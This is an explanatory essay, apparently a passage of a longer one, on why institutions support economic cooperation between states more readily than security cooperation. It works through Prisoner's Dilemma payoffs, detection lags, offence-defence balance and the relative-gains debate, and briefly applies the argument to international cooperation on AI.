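# Why institutions foster economic cooperation more readily than security cooperation, and what this means for AI

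## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

States have built lasting rules for trade and money far more readily than for armaments. In the early 1980s two American political scientists, Robert Jervis and Charles Lipson, attributed much of the difference to what happens when an agreement fails. A government loses some exports when a trading partner cheats, and can retaliate, but it may lose a war when a military rival cheats, and may not discover the cheating until the rival has gained an advantage. Their argument has become part of a long debate over institutionalism, the school of international relations that studies how rules can influence states when no higher authority enforces them.

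Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, presented the difference between the two fields as a puzzle. States depend on one another in both. Whether a tariff or a missile programme benefits the government that adopts it depends on how other governments respond. States can also gain jointly in both fields. Two countries with low tariffs are usually richer than two with high tariffs, and two rivals with small arsenals can be as safe as two with large ones, at lower cost. Yet cooperative rules are common in trade and rare in arms control, so a shared need for rules cannot fully explain why they form.

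Anarchy cannot explain the gap between economic and security cooperation either, because it applies to both trade and arms. In this literature, the word means the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law among them, not chaos. Thomas Hobbes had argued that people without a common power over them would live in a state of war. Lipson answered that governments had managed to set up some effective joint controls without such a power, above all in economic matters.

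### The debate over institutions

Much of the groundwork for the argument came from the study of the world economy. According to a popular theory in the 1970s, strong economic rules existed because a single dominant power, or hegemon, had the means and the motive to supply them for everyone. By the early 1980s American dominance had weakened, but many of the rules had survived. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argued that self-interested governments have their own reasons to want such rules, and that maintaining an institution is easier than creating one.

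Jervis's article on security had appeared two years earlier in Stephen Krasner's *International regimes* (1982), a special issue of *International Organization*. Krasner's introduction, *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, grouped it with an article by Arthur Stein and with Keohane's *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982). Jervis, Stein and Keohane all accepted that states compete for power under anarchy, but held that institutions can still matter under restrictive conditions, when states acting separately reach a result that some agreement could improve for everyone.

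An institution here is a lasting set of rules, with or without an organisation, that shapes how states behave toward one another. Writers of the time usually said "regime", meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures that steer governments' expectations in one issue area. An issue area is a set of questions that governments negotiate together, normally through the same ministries or closely coordinated ones. Keohane stressed that the subject matter does not fix its borders. Governments can redraw them by changing which officials meet about which questions. Half a century before he wrote, governments handled shipping, fishing and other maritime questions separately, and no oceans issue area existed. In the 1960s cotton textiles had their own international agreement, separate from synthetic fibres.

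### The Prisoner's Dilemma

These writers used a game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to show how states can miss a bargain that would suit them all. A prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. In Keohane's version, if both stay silent, each spends thirty days in jail, and if both confess, each spends a year there. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the silent partner serves five years. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, since going free is better than serving thirty days and serving one year is better than serving five. Both therefore confess and serve a year, when they would have served only thirty days if both had stayed silent.

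For states, cooperating means keeping an agreement, and defection means breaking or exploiting it. Each state's payoff depends on both choices. A state receives T (the temptation) if it defects alone, R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the row player's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

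| | Other state cooperates | Other state defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
| **State defects** | T, S (4, 1) | P, P (2, 2) |

The standard definition also requires R to exceed the average of S and T, here 3 against 2.5, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Lipson noted that this is the only two-player game in which each side has a single best choice and those choices together produce a result that both dislike. Promises do not help, because a player who expects to gain by breaking a promise will break it. A player that feels morally bound to keep its word has different payoffs and is therefore playing a different game.

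Governments have reasoned this way. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it built a railway and Russia did not, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent the money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building. It did not mention the case in which neither side built, which would have spared both the expense.

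A state in this game has two motives for defecting, the hope of T and the fear of S. Jervis thought the fear was the greater obstacle to cooperation, and the later argument about trade and arms depends largely on S.

The incentives change when the same players meet repeatedly. A state that defects gets T once, but its partner then defects in return, and the first state gets P in later rounds instead of R. If governments care enough about those later rounds, even a selfish one can do better by cooperating steadily. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied. A player using it cooperates first, then copies the other side's last move. Lipson pointed out that its stability depends on prompt retaliation. The injured state therefore has to notice the defection and still be able to respond.

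### What institutions add

Repeated play needs no treaty or secretariat, so why do governments bother with institutions? Keohane approached the question through an example in which soot from a paint factory dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The factory could clean up its emissions for $10,000, while moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry will pay it to clean up, because any payment between those two sums leaves both owners better off. But Coase assumed a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these. Keohane therefore inverted Coase's theorem, arguing that governments want institutions because institutions partly supply the conditions Coase assumed.

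Information was the most important item on his list. A government worries that its partner will deceive it, much as the buyer of a used car worries about getting a bad one. An institution helps its members see how the others behave. It also makes bargaining easier. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed postwar trade and later grew into the World Trade Organization, gave negotiators a regular forum and a set of general principles that they did not have to renegotiate for each tariff. Because the same officials dealt with many questions at once, they could exchange a concession on one for a favour on another.

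Institutions also link states' dealings with each other over time. Without GATT, a discriminatory tariff would have been a single unfriendly act, but under GATT it became a violation that justified retaliation and affected a large number of other issues. Keohane described this as a change from a single-play game to a repeated one.

Keohane compared institutions to contracts between parties who expect to keep doing business. Institutions don't amount to a government, since states bend and break the rules and enforcement is rarely automatic. Much of their value comes from helping each side predict what the other will do.

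### Why security is harder

These benefits take time, and a state has to survive long enough to collect them. Lipson gave two reasons why this is harder in security than in trade. One is the immediate and possibly grave loss a state suffers when it cooperates and its rival does not. John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of institutionalism, adopted this point in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95) and explained how the loss could happen. Military technology allows the balance of power to shift quickly, and a state that cheats may use that shift to inflict a decisive defeat. A state that loses badly enough in the first round cannot retaliate later.

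Trade seldom poses that kind of threat. A new tariff hurts particular industries, and the injured government can respond with a tariff of its own. Jervis wrote in 1978 that cooperation does best where a state suffers little if others exploit it but loses a lot over the long run if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thought such situations were more common in economic affairs. That generalisation is hard to dispute, though it doesn't establish which particular issues fit it.

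Lipson's other reason was the danger of inadequate monitoring. Opponents of SALT II, the American-Soviet treaty of 1979 on strategic weapons, complained that the United States could not reliably check Soviet compliance. Lipson attributed this difficulty to the characteristics of particular weapons, the wording of the treaty and the limits of surveillance from a distance, since the treaty gave neither side inspectors on the other's soil. Defections can be hidden in trade too, because governments can keep out foreign goods with measures other than tariffs. Lipson considered making such barriers more visible to foreign producers a major accomplishment of the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of the 1970s. Monitoring is therefore a problem in both fields, which differ most in the consequences of missing a violation.

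Jervis had reached a similar conclusion in 1982 from the nature of security. He argued that security is inherently competitive, that mistakes about it have serious consequences, and that states have trouble judging how much security they have or need.

States can end up in this competition even if none of them wants a war. Jervis had already described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that if that fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Countries are rivals in trade too, but a country that grows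 richer by exporting does not usually make its customers less secure.

How dangerous a mistake is depends on a state's position. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it followed every disturbance on the Continent far more anxiously.

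Officials of one government can look at the same arsenal and disagree about how much security is enough. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that such a lead made catastrophe all but certain. A government that cannot settle this question internally will struggle to decide what limits it could accept in a treaty.

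### How far the claim reaches

The argument is that institutions can foster security cooperation, but less readily than economic cooperation, and that the difference depends on conditions. Jervis regarded the Concert of Europe, the great powers' system of mutual restraint after 1815, as a working security institution. He added in a footnote that the crucial variable may be how sharply interests conflict, since some security issues divide states less than some economic ones. Keohane used the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons as one of his standard examples of an institution.

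Economic cooperation is not automatic, and states can suddenly defect from it. Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state's selfish policy happens to suit the others. Trade is rarely harmonious, because governments protect industries that lose from imports and so push the cost of adjustment abroad. Lipson acknowledged exceptions to his contrast between economic and security cooperation, mainly in monetary affairs. The most notable came on 15 August 1971, when the United States stopped converting dollars into gold, abandoning a commitment central to the postwar currency system. By Keohane's account, the system's specific rules were gone within a few years. Governments still subscribed to its main norm, that no state should manipulate its exchange rate for national advantage, though less formally and probably less effectively. The episode counts against any claim that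 economic promises are secure, but it fits the narrower claim fairly well, since the other governments could absorb the loss and carry on negotiating.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the argument divides world politics into two realms. Mearsheimer thought institutionalists made this division, and cited Lipson's remark that economic and security issues have "significantly different institutional arrangements". Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, rejected any clean division and argued that institutions that supply information should be especially useful where states would otherwise plan for the worst. Lipson's reasoning fits their view better. He analysed both fields with the same game, in which the size of the loss and the quality of monitoring varied. On that reasoning, an economic issue with sudden, hidden and ruinous losses should be about as hard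 to regulate as arms, and a military issue with small, visible losses should be about as easy to regulate as trade.

Artificial intelligence is a hard case because it is both an economic and a security matter. Companies sell AI systems across borders like other software, and armed forces use much of the same technology. A trade ministry can see a limit on AI as a market rule while a defence ministry sees it as an arms limit. If the argument is right, institutions are likely to foster cooperation on market rules but unlikely to do so on arms limits.

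## Why does a broken promise cost more in security than in trade?

A very low S, the payoff for cooperating alone, helps explain why states cooperate so rarely on arms when they doubt each other's intentions. In the simplest model of repeated dealings, S makes no difference. Secrecy and attacks that leave the victim unable to respond, both common in military competition, make cooperation even harder.

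### When retaliation is certain

This section uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. These are common values that Axelrod used in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. They are only illustrative. Nobody has measured a treaty or an invasion on this scale, so the direction and rough size of an effect matter more than its exact value.

Each state also has a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes next round and 2.43 if it comes the round after. A payoff of x in every round forever is worth x/(1 − δ), so permanent cooperation at 3 a round is worth 30. The political scientist Kenneth Oye pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that δ varies with politics. A leader in a final term is likely to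 care less about later rounds than one running for re-election. A state will also discount the future more heavily if it thinks the relationship may end.

Suppose both states cooperate until one defects, and the other then defects for ever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* lists this rule, the grim strategy, alongside tit-for-tat as a way to punish players who fail to cooperate. It is harsher than tit-for-tat, but it keeps the arithmetic short. A state that cooperates earns R/(1 − δ). A state that defects earns T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

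δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, where cooperation and defection are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection only 14.

S does not appear in this condition, so the threshold would still be 0.5 if S were −1,000 instead of 0. The victim bears the loss, so a state considering cheating ignores it. The potential victim can ignore it too, as long as it is certain that its partner has made the same calculation and prefers to cooperate.

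A tariff comes fairly close to this model. Exporters notice it as soon as they pay it, their government can respond with its own tariff, and both countries expect to trade for decades. The model requires that neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, nothing would deter defection in that round, so nothing would deter it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye thought this objection had limited importance in world politics, since governments do not generally know when their dealings will end.

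People in laboratory experiments respond to these incentives. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that players were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. An earlier experiment, reported by the same researchers in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, included games in which cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Players in those games cooperated less as they gained experience, until they did so about as rarely as people who play only once. Laboratory stakes are tiny compared with those of a war, but the results support the view that cooperation will not last if the parties gain more by cheating.

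Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium if each side expects the other to do so. A government therefore has to judge which kind of partner it has, and this is where S starts to matter.

### Doubt about the partner

Suppose the partner follows the grim strategy with probability p and otherwise defects in every round. A government must decide whether to cooperate first without knowing which kind of partner it has. With δ = 0.9, its total payoffs are as follows:

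| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate first** | 30 | S + 9 |
| **Defect throughout** | 14 | 10 |

If the partner reciprocates, cooperating first earns the government 16 more than defecting. If the partner always defects, it earns P − S less, because the government receives S instead of P in the opening round, before it stops cooperating. Cooperating first therefore pays if

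16p ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

When S is 0, p must be at least about 0.06 for cooperation to be worth trying, so a government can try it even with a partner it thinks is almost certainly hostile. When S is −20, p must be at least about 0.57, although the temptation to cheat is the same because T, R and P have not changed. In the second case, two governments that would both have kept an agreement may still refuse to sign it if each thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other will keep it.

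Impatience raises the required confidence. If δ is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the advantage of cooperating with a reciprocating partner falls from 16 to 1, so the required confidence rises to 0.5 when S is 0 and to about 0.95 when S is −20.

This minimum level of confidence also helps predict how people will play in experiments. When experimenters vary S, players change how often they cooperate, whether or not they can talk to each other, although they cooperate more when they can. The simplest condition leaves out this effect of S.

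A government that lowers a tariff and finds that its partner has not followed can usually raise it again, after losing some sales and annoying some manufacturers. A government that has dismantled missiles while its rival secretly kept its own may not get the chance to rebuild them. Jervis also pointed out that a state that can absorb a betrayal need not commit itself at the same moment as its partner. It can wait to see what the partner does, and it need not defect merely because the partner might.

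States can therefore encourage cooperation by making each other less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened sites. That would have made a surprise attack less disastrous for Moscow and given it less reason to fear one. But Jervis recognised that the United States would lose some of its power to coerce the Soviet Union, and that Moscow might use the protection as a shield for hostile acts elsewhere.

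Dividing a bargain into small steps has a similar effect. Oye gives the example of a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. Both sides have less reason to cheat if they exchange the oil and the money in instalments. In the model with S = −20, if the states play the first round at a tenth of the full stakes and every later round at full stakes, the required confidence falls from 0.57 to about 0.11. This is because a partner that always defects reveals this in the first round, when it can do little harm.

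This remedy is weak against a patient cheat, who would behave well through the small steps and defect at a large one. Small steps also suit trade better than arms control. Trade negotiators can spread a liberalisation over thousands of products and many years. Armed forces can retire missiles in batches too, but each batch is riskier than the last, because a small hidden stock matters more as the remaining arsenal shrinks.

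### Slow discovery

So far the victim has known about a defection by the next round. A secret weapons programme can remain hidden for much longer. Let k be the detection lag, measured in rounds. The defector now earns T for k rounds before it drops to P, and the condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ [(T − R)/(T − P)]^(1/k)

With the original payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5 when k is 1, 0.84 when k is 4 and 0.93 when k is 10. The threshold rises because the defector collects more before the punishment starts, and a later punishment counts for less. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep an agreement if it expected the other side to discover a violation within six rounds, but would break it if it expected discovery to take seven.

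Delay also harms a state that is unsure of its partner, because the state goes on cooperating, and losing, until it finds out. The next table gives the confidence it needs before cooperating first, again with δ = 0.9:

| | S = 0 | S = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery after one round** | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| **Discovery after four rounds** | 0.36 | 0.92 |

A broken promise is much more harmful when the loss is severe and the victim discovers the breach slowly than when only one of these is true. A government facing both risks has to be nearly certain that its partner will keep its promise, and few governments are ever that certain of a military rival.

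Trade has hidden defections too, as Lipson's example of non-tariff barriers showed. Oye gave both indirect export subsidies and violations of arms control agreements as examples of actions that governments may be unable to detect. Governments can also disagree about what counts as a violation. The United States and the European Community argued over whether support for particular domestic industries amounted to an export subsidy, and the United States and the Soviet Union had very different views of what their détente agreement prohibited.

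Mistaken alarms are a danger too. If two players both use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then keep taking turns to defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a long game even a small chance of error lowers their average payoff to that of two players who choose at random. With the payoffs used here, that is 2.25 a round instead of 3. More forgiving strategies often do better. In one computer tournament where each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat came sixth out of twenty-one. One of the strategies that beat it retaliates only after two defections in a row.

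Forgiveness, though, means accepting S a second time. A trade ministry can tolerate one suspicious shipment of subsidised steel and wait for another, but a defence ministry that suspects a hidden missile force has less room to wait. It can shorten the detection lag by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then retaliate more often against violations that never happened.

Inspection helps with both problems. Jervis thought that even perfect inspection could not rule out a change in a rival's intentions, but that it would relieve immediate worries and warn of later dangers. Inspectors also have to report bad news honestly. *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that a government facing a possible enemy should want to be only as confident as the facts justify. An institution that reassured its members regardless of the evidence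 would risk a disaster.

### Defections that leave no second round

Retaliation deters only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose a defection disables the victim with probability q, and the winner then earns V = 4 in every later round. With probability 1 − q the victim survives and both sides receive P, as before. The defector's average payoff after the first round is therefore no longer P but (1 − q)P + qV, which here equals 1 + 3q. Putting this in place of P in the original condition gives the following thresholds:

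| Chance of disabling the victim (q) | Minimum δ for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.62 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 |

Once q reaches 2/3, no δ below 1 will sustain cooperation, because the defector gets T and can then expect at least as much in each later round as cooperation would have brought. Above 2/3, caring more about the future makes defection more attractive, since a far-sighted government gives more weight to the years of dominance that may follow a successful attack.

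A tariff puts q at or near zero. It may bankrupt some firms in the other country, but that country can still impose a tariff in return. A surprise attack, by contrast, can destroy the forces that would have answered it. Oye used this difference to separate games that repeat from games that in effect happen once. When attackers have the advantage, an attack changes the choices and payoffs in every later round, so the situation resembles a single play. But if a rival raises its military budget this year, a country can usually match it next year, and the basic situation stays much the same. By this standard, a good deal of ordinary arms competition is closer to trade than to surprise attack.

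Economic policy also has one-off moves. When governments hold each other's money as reserves, a devaluation imposes a sudden loss on every government that holds the devalued currency, and later good behaviour does not undo it. Oye counted this as close to a single-play game. But those governments survive and can retaliate elsewhere, as they could after the dollar's break with gold in 1971.

The value of winning matters as much as the chance of winning. Jervis listed reasons why conquest may bring little: the territory may lack raw materials, the people may resist absorption, a garrison may cost more than the land yields, and other states may arm against the victor. Bismarck faced this last problem after 1871, when he wanted the other powers to help him preserve the new order but they distrusted him because of his earlier wars. If V is only 2, a δ of about 0.67 is enough to sustain cooperation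 even when victory is certain.

A state that fears a decisive attack has a reason to strike first, and its rival knows this. Lipson noted in 1984 that as both superpowers had grown more afraid of a pre-emptive strike, cooperation on strategic weapons had become harder just when they needed it most.

### Offence, defence and the appearance of weapons

Jervis argued in 1978 that a defection is decisive in some military rivalries and not in others, depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

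He defined the offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separated this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step will be smaller again, and the arms race dies down. The second is whether a state with given forces does better to strike or to wait. If striking first wins wars, a crisis becomes dangerous even when neither government wanted a war.

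In the model, a strong offence raises q and lowers S. Governments' beliefs about q can matter more than its true value. Bismarck's short, easy victories persuaded European leaders before 1914 that the next war would also be quick. They recruited allies in advance, armed heavily and felt pressure to mobilise first. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

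Nuclear weapons complicate the link between destructiveness and distrust. No state could defend its cities against a large nuclear attack, so the potential loss was enormous. But if each side can still retaliate after a first strike, neither gains by attacking first, because the attacker will also be destroyed. Jervis regarded this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. He estimated that the United States was spending less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. In the model, even a terrible loss undermines cooperation only if the victim cannot respond to it.

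His other variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state with no wish to expand can show this by what it buys, which raises its neighbours' estimate of p. A state preparing to attack has to acquire weapons that reveal its intentions, which shortens the detection lag. Governments can also agree to ban offensive weapons and keep the rest.

Diplomats between the world wars disagreed about whether offensive and defensive weapons could be told apart. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even without a sharp line, practical people could see that some weapons were well to one side. Both had a point. Most countries at the disarmament conferences could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy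 guns were especially useful to an attacker. But anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, covered Egypt's advance against Israel in 1973, and Hitler built fortifications in the west partly to gain more freedom to act in central Europe.

The purpose of a weapon can also depend on what the other side owns. Jervis compared land-based missiles with missiles on submarines. A land-based missile could retaliate against cities or destroy enemy missiles in their silos, so each side had reason to worry when the other built more. Submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not used to find and sink other submarines. If both superpowers had relied on them, each could have built as many as it wanted without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

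Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

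He thought Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, although the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises. Most of history came closest to the world in which offensive and defensive forces look alike but defenders have the advantage, which leaves a fair amount of room for cooperation.

States can sometimes agree to move from one world towards another. Under the Washington naval treaties of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms were meant to leave each country able to defend its home waters but too weak to attack across the ocean.

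The scheme is easier to apply in hindsight. European leaders misjudged the balance between offence and defence in 1914, and Britain and France misjudged it again in the 1930s, when they expected another war of fixed lines. Jervis himself could not say in 1978 whether new anti-tank weapons had restored the advantage of the defence. The balance is of limited help to a government deciding whether to trust a rival next year, because experts may not be able to measure it until after a war. For AI, it is similarly uncertain how long a rival could hide a major advance and how decisive that advance would be.

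### Payoffs, time and numbers in both fields

Oye's article introduced case studies on war, arms races, trade and money. In the concluding essay, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) attributed much of the variation in cooperation to three factors: how far the players' interests coincide, how much weight the future carries (the "shadow of the future") and how many players there are. Oye had pointed out that none of the three is specific to economics or security. A trade dispute can have worse payoffs than an arms negotiation, and a military relationship can have a longer future than a financial one.

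States may have no common interest in cooperating. Oye called this Deadlock, a game in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both preferred an arms race to arms control, no inspection system could have helped them, because they would have had no common interest for it to protect. The same applies to trade if one government wants to be self-sufficient. Some apparent failures of trust are probably Deadlock, which is more likely when a state cares about its rival's gains as well as its own.

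Cooperation usually becomes harder as the number of players grows. More governments have to find a common interest, and it is more likely that one of them is too impatient, too weak at home or too poorly informed to carry out a strategy of reciprocity. Retaliation is also harder to direct at a single defector. In a prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners, if one confesses, the others can punish that one only by confessing too, which hurts them all. Oye saw the same problem in the alliances of 1914, where retaliating against one member meant retaliating against its allies.

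Trade has no natural advantage in the number of parties involved. The main strategic arms talks of the Cold War involved two governments, while GATT had dozens of members. But trade negotiators could reduce the number, since a country can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to another. An embargo on military technology does not allow this, because a single supplier that sells anyway can give the target what it needs. The Western allies and Japan ran such an embargo against the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. Its agreed list of prohibited goods at least made clear which sales counted as a defection, so members had no cause to retaliate over other sales.

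Group size alone does not determine whether states cooperate. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of cooperation in large populations and emphasises who deals with whom, what they know about each other and which rewards and punishments they can use. Institutions can change all three to some extent. CoCom's list improved what its members knew, and GATT gave an injured exporter an accepted way to retaliate against one country without starting a wider trade war.

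Reciprocity also requires a government that can change course, and domestic interests obstruct this in both trade and security. Manufacturers who compete with imports oppose removing a tariff even when another country has lowered its own, and arms makers and military planners oppose cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its equivalent.

Axelrod and Keohane added that how well reciprocity works depends on the institutions around it and on how governments link issues. Linking issues can let a government retaliate when the original issue gives it no later chance to do so. For example, a government that fears a sudden devaluation can threaten to respond with trade restrictions, which it can keep up year after year. The threat has force because the two countries will still be trading after the devaluation. It would do little to deter a government that expected to win a war outright,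 because the defeated government might be unable to carry it out.

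## Is the obstacle the issue or the rival?

The calculations so far assume that each government cares only about its own payoff, so it prefers 5 to 3 whatever the other side receives. Realists, who think that states under anarchy compete mainly for power and survival, object that any government dealing with a possible enemy also cares who gains more, whether the deal is about trade or arms. If the realists are right, trade may have looked easier than arms control largely because states trade with friends and negotiate arms limits with enemies.

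### Grieco's utility

The American political scientist Joseph Grieco made the best-known version of this objection. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists such as Keohane and Lipson had misunderstood what anarchy does to states. They took it to mean that nobody enforces promises. Grieco thought it also meant that nobody will rescue a state from attack, so a state has to watch its partner's growing strength even if the partner keeps every promise. It therefore cares about relative gains (what it gains compared with its rival) as well as absolute gains (what it gains in itself). He wrote a state's utility as

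U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. When k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff, as in the earlier calculations. When k is 1, falling one unit further behind bothers it as much as losing one unit outright.

The next table applies the formula to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last row shows how confident a government must be in its partner to cooperate first, again with δ = 0.9.

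| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| **R** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **S** | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| **Minimum δ for cooperation** | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| **Confidence needed** | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

A state that defects alone receives 5 while its partner receives nothing. With k at 0.5, its lead of 5 is worth an extra 2.5 to it, so T rises to 7.5. R and P stay the same because both sides receive equal amounts. The threshold for repeated cooperation becomes (7.5 − 3)/(7.5 − 1), or about 0.69. With k at 1, it is 7/9, or about 0.78. Rivalry makes cheating more tempting and being cheated worse, even though the material payoffs are the same.

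Concern for relative gains does not by itself ruin a bargain that benefits both sides equally, and its effect is smaller than realist rhetoric might suggest. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep this agreement until k passed 3.2, when it would mind falling one unit behind more than three times as much as losing one unit.

Unequal bargains are more fragile. Suppose a trade pact would give one state 3 and the other 6, and each would get 1 without it. If k is 0.5, the first state values the pact at 1.5 and signs. If k is 1, it values the pact at 0 and refuses, even though the pact would triple its payoff. Perfect inspection would not change its mind, because it isn't worried about cheating, but a side payment might. If the other state handed over 1, the split would be 4 and 5, and the first state would value the pact at 3.

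Grieco described states as defensive, anxious not to fall behind, but in his formula they also benefit from getting ahead. With k at 1, a state would accept a loss of 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on its partner. If the penalty applied only when a state was behind, T would return to 5 and the minimum δ to 0.50 for any k. S would still fall, and the required confidence would still rise, to about 0.27 when k is 1. For a purely defensive state, then, rivalry hinders cooperation through the fear of being exploited, which inspection can partly relieve.

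Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, to vary. He thought it would be higher with a long-standing adversary than with an old ally, higher for a state whose relative power was declining, and higher in security than in economic matters. He also expected it to be higher where a state could easily turn its gains into power, and to stay above zero even between allies. In his account, then, both the issue and the rival can be obstacles to cooperation.

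### Quarrels among friends

Mearsheimer used three studies to show that relative gains matter in economic affairs. Krasner examined attempts at cooperation in international communications and found that governments worried deeply about who gained more but hardly at all about cheating. Grieco studied how the United States and the European Community carried out the GATT agreements on non-tariff barriers, and found that the agreements' success depended mainly on how the gains were distributed, not on fear of cheating. Michael Mastanduno found the same concern about relative gains in American policy towards Japan on the FSX fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

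These findings are a problem for a theory based on cheating, but they are weaker evidence about military rivalry. The governments concerned were mostly American allies, and Mearsheimer accepted that the United States had little to fear from them militarily. He suggested other motives that could make governments haggle over shares without any thought of war. According to strategic trade theory, a government can make its country richer by helping its own firms get ahead of foreign competitors. People may also dislike doing worse than others.

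Haggling can still be a serious obstacle. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) questioned the assumption that trade, finance and arms control have fundamentally different strategic structures. In his account, states in any field must first agree on terms and then enforce them. Enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because cheats have more to lose. But bargaining is harder, because each side will live with the terms for years and has more reason to hold out for better ones. Long trading relationships may therefore delay trade agreements, even though they make the agreements easier to enforce.

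### When a gap is dangerous

Much of the reply to Grieco concerned when a state should mind a partner's larger gain. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the effect weakens quickly with more than two.

A simplified example, which is not Snidal's own model, shows why. A deal would give one state 2 and its partner 5, and without it both would get nothing. If k is 1 and these are the only two states, the first state values the deal at −1 and refuses. Now add three states that take no part and gain nothing. If the first state compares itself with the average of all four others, which is 1.25, it values the deal at 2.75. It loses ground to its partner but gains on the other three. Refusing would also be risky, because the partner could make the same deal with another state.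 And a state that falls behind can look for allies among the others.

The result depends on how a state's fears are divided among other states. If the first state worries only about its partner, the deal is still worth −1 however many bystanders there are. Snidal conceded that relative gains can matter when there are few states, or when some are much stronger than the rest. Mearsheimer replied that those conditions have held for most of history, with five or six great powers of unequal strength. Grieco objected that Snidal's model assumed away most of the problem by dividing the gains equally. Snidal answered in 1993 with a further proof that his main result did not need that assumption. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect two leading powers to cooperate if they fear each other far more than anyone else.

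In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell argued that the dispute did not have to rest on different assumptions about what states want. The states in his model care only about absolute gains, but they face constraints that can turn a relative loss today into an absolute loss later, depending on what a rival can do with its advantage. The most important constraint is the cost of using force.

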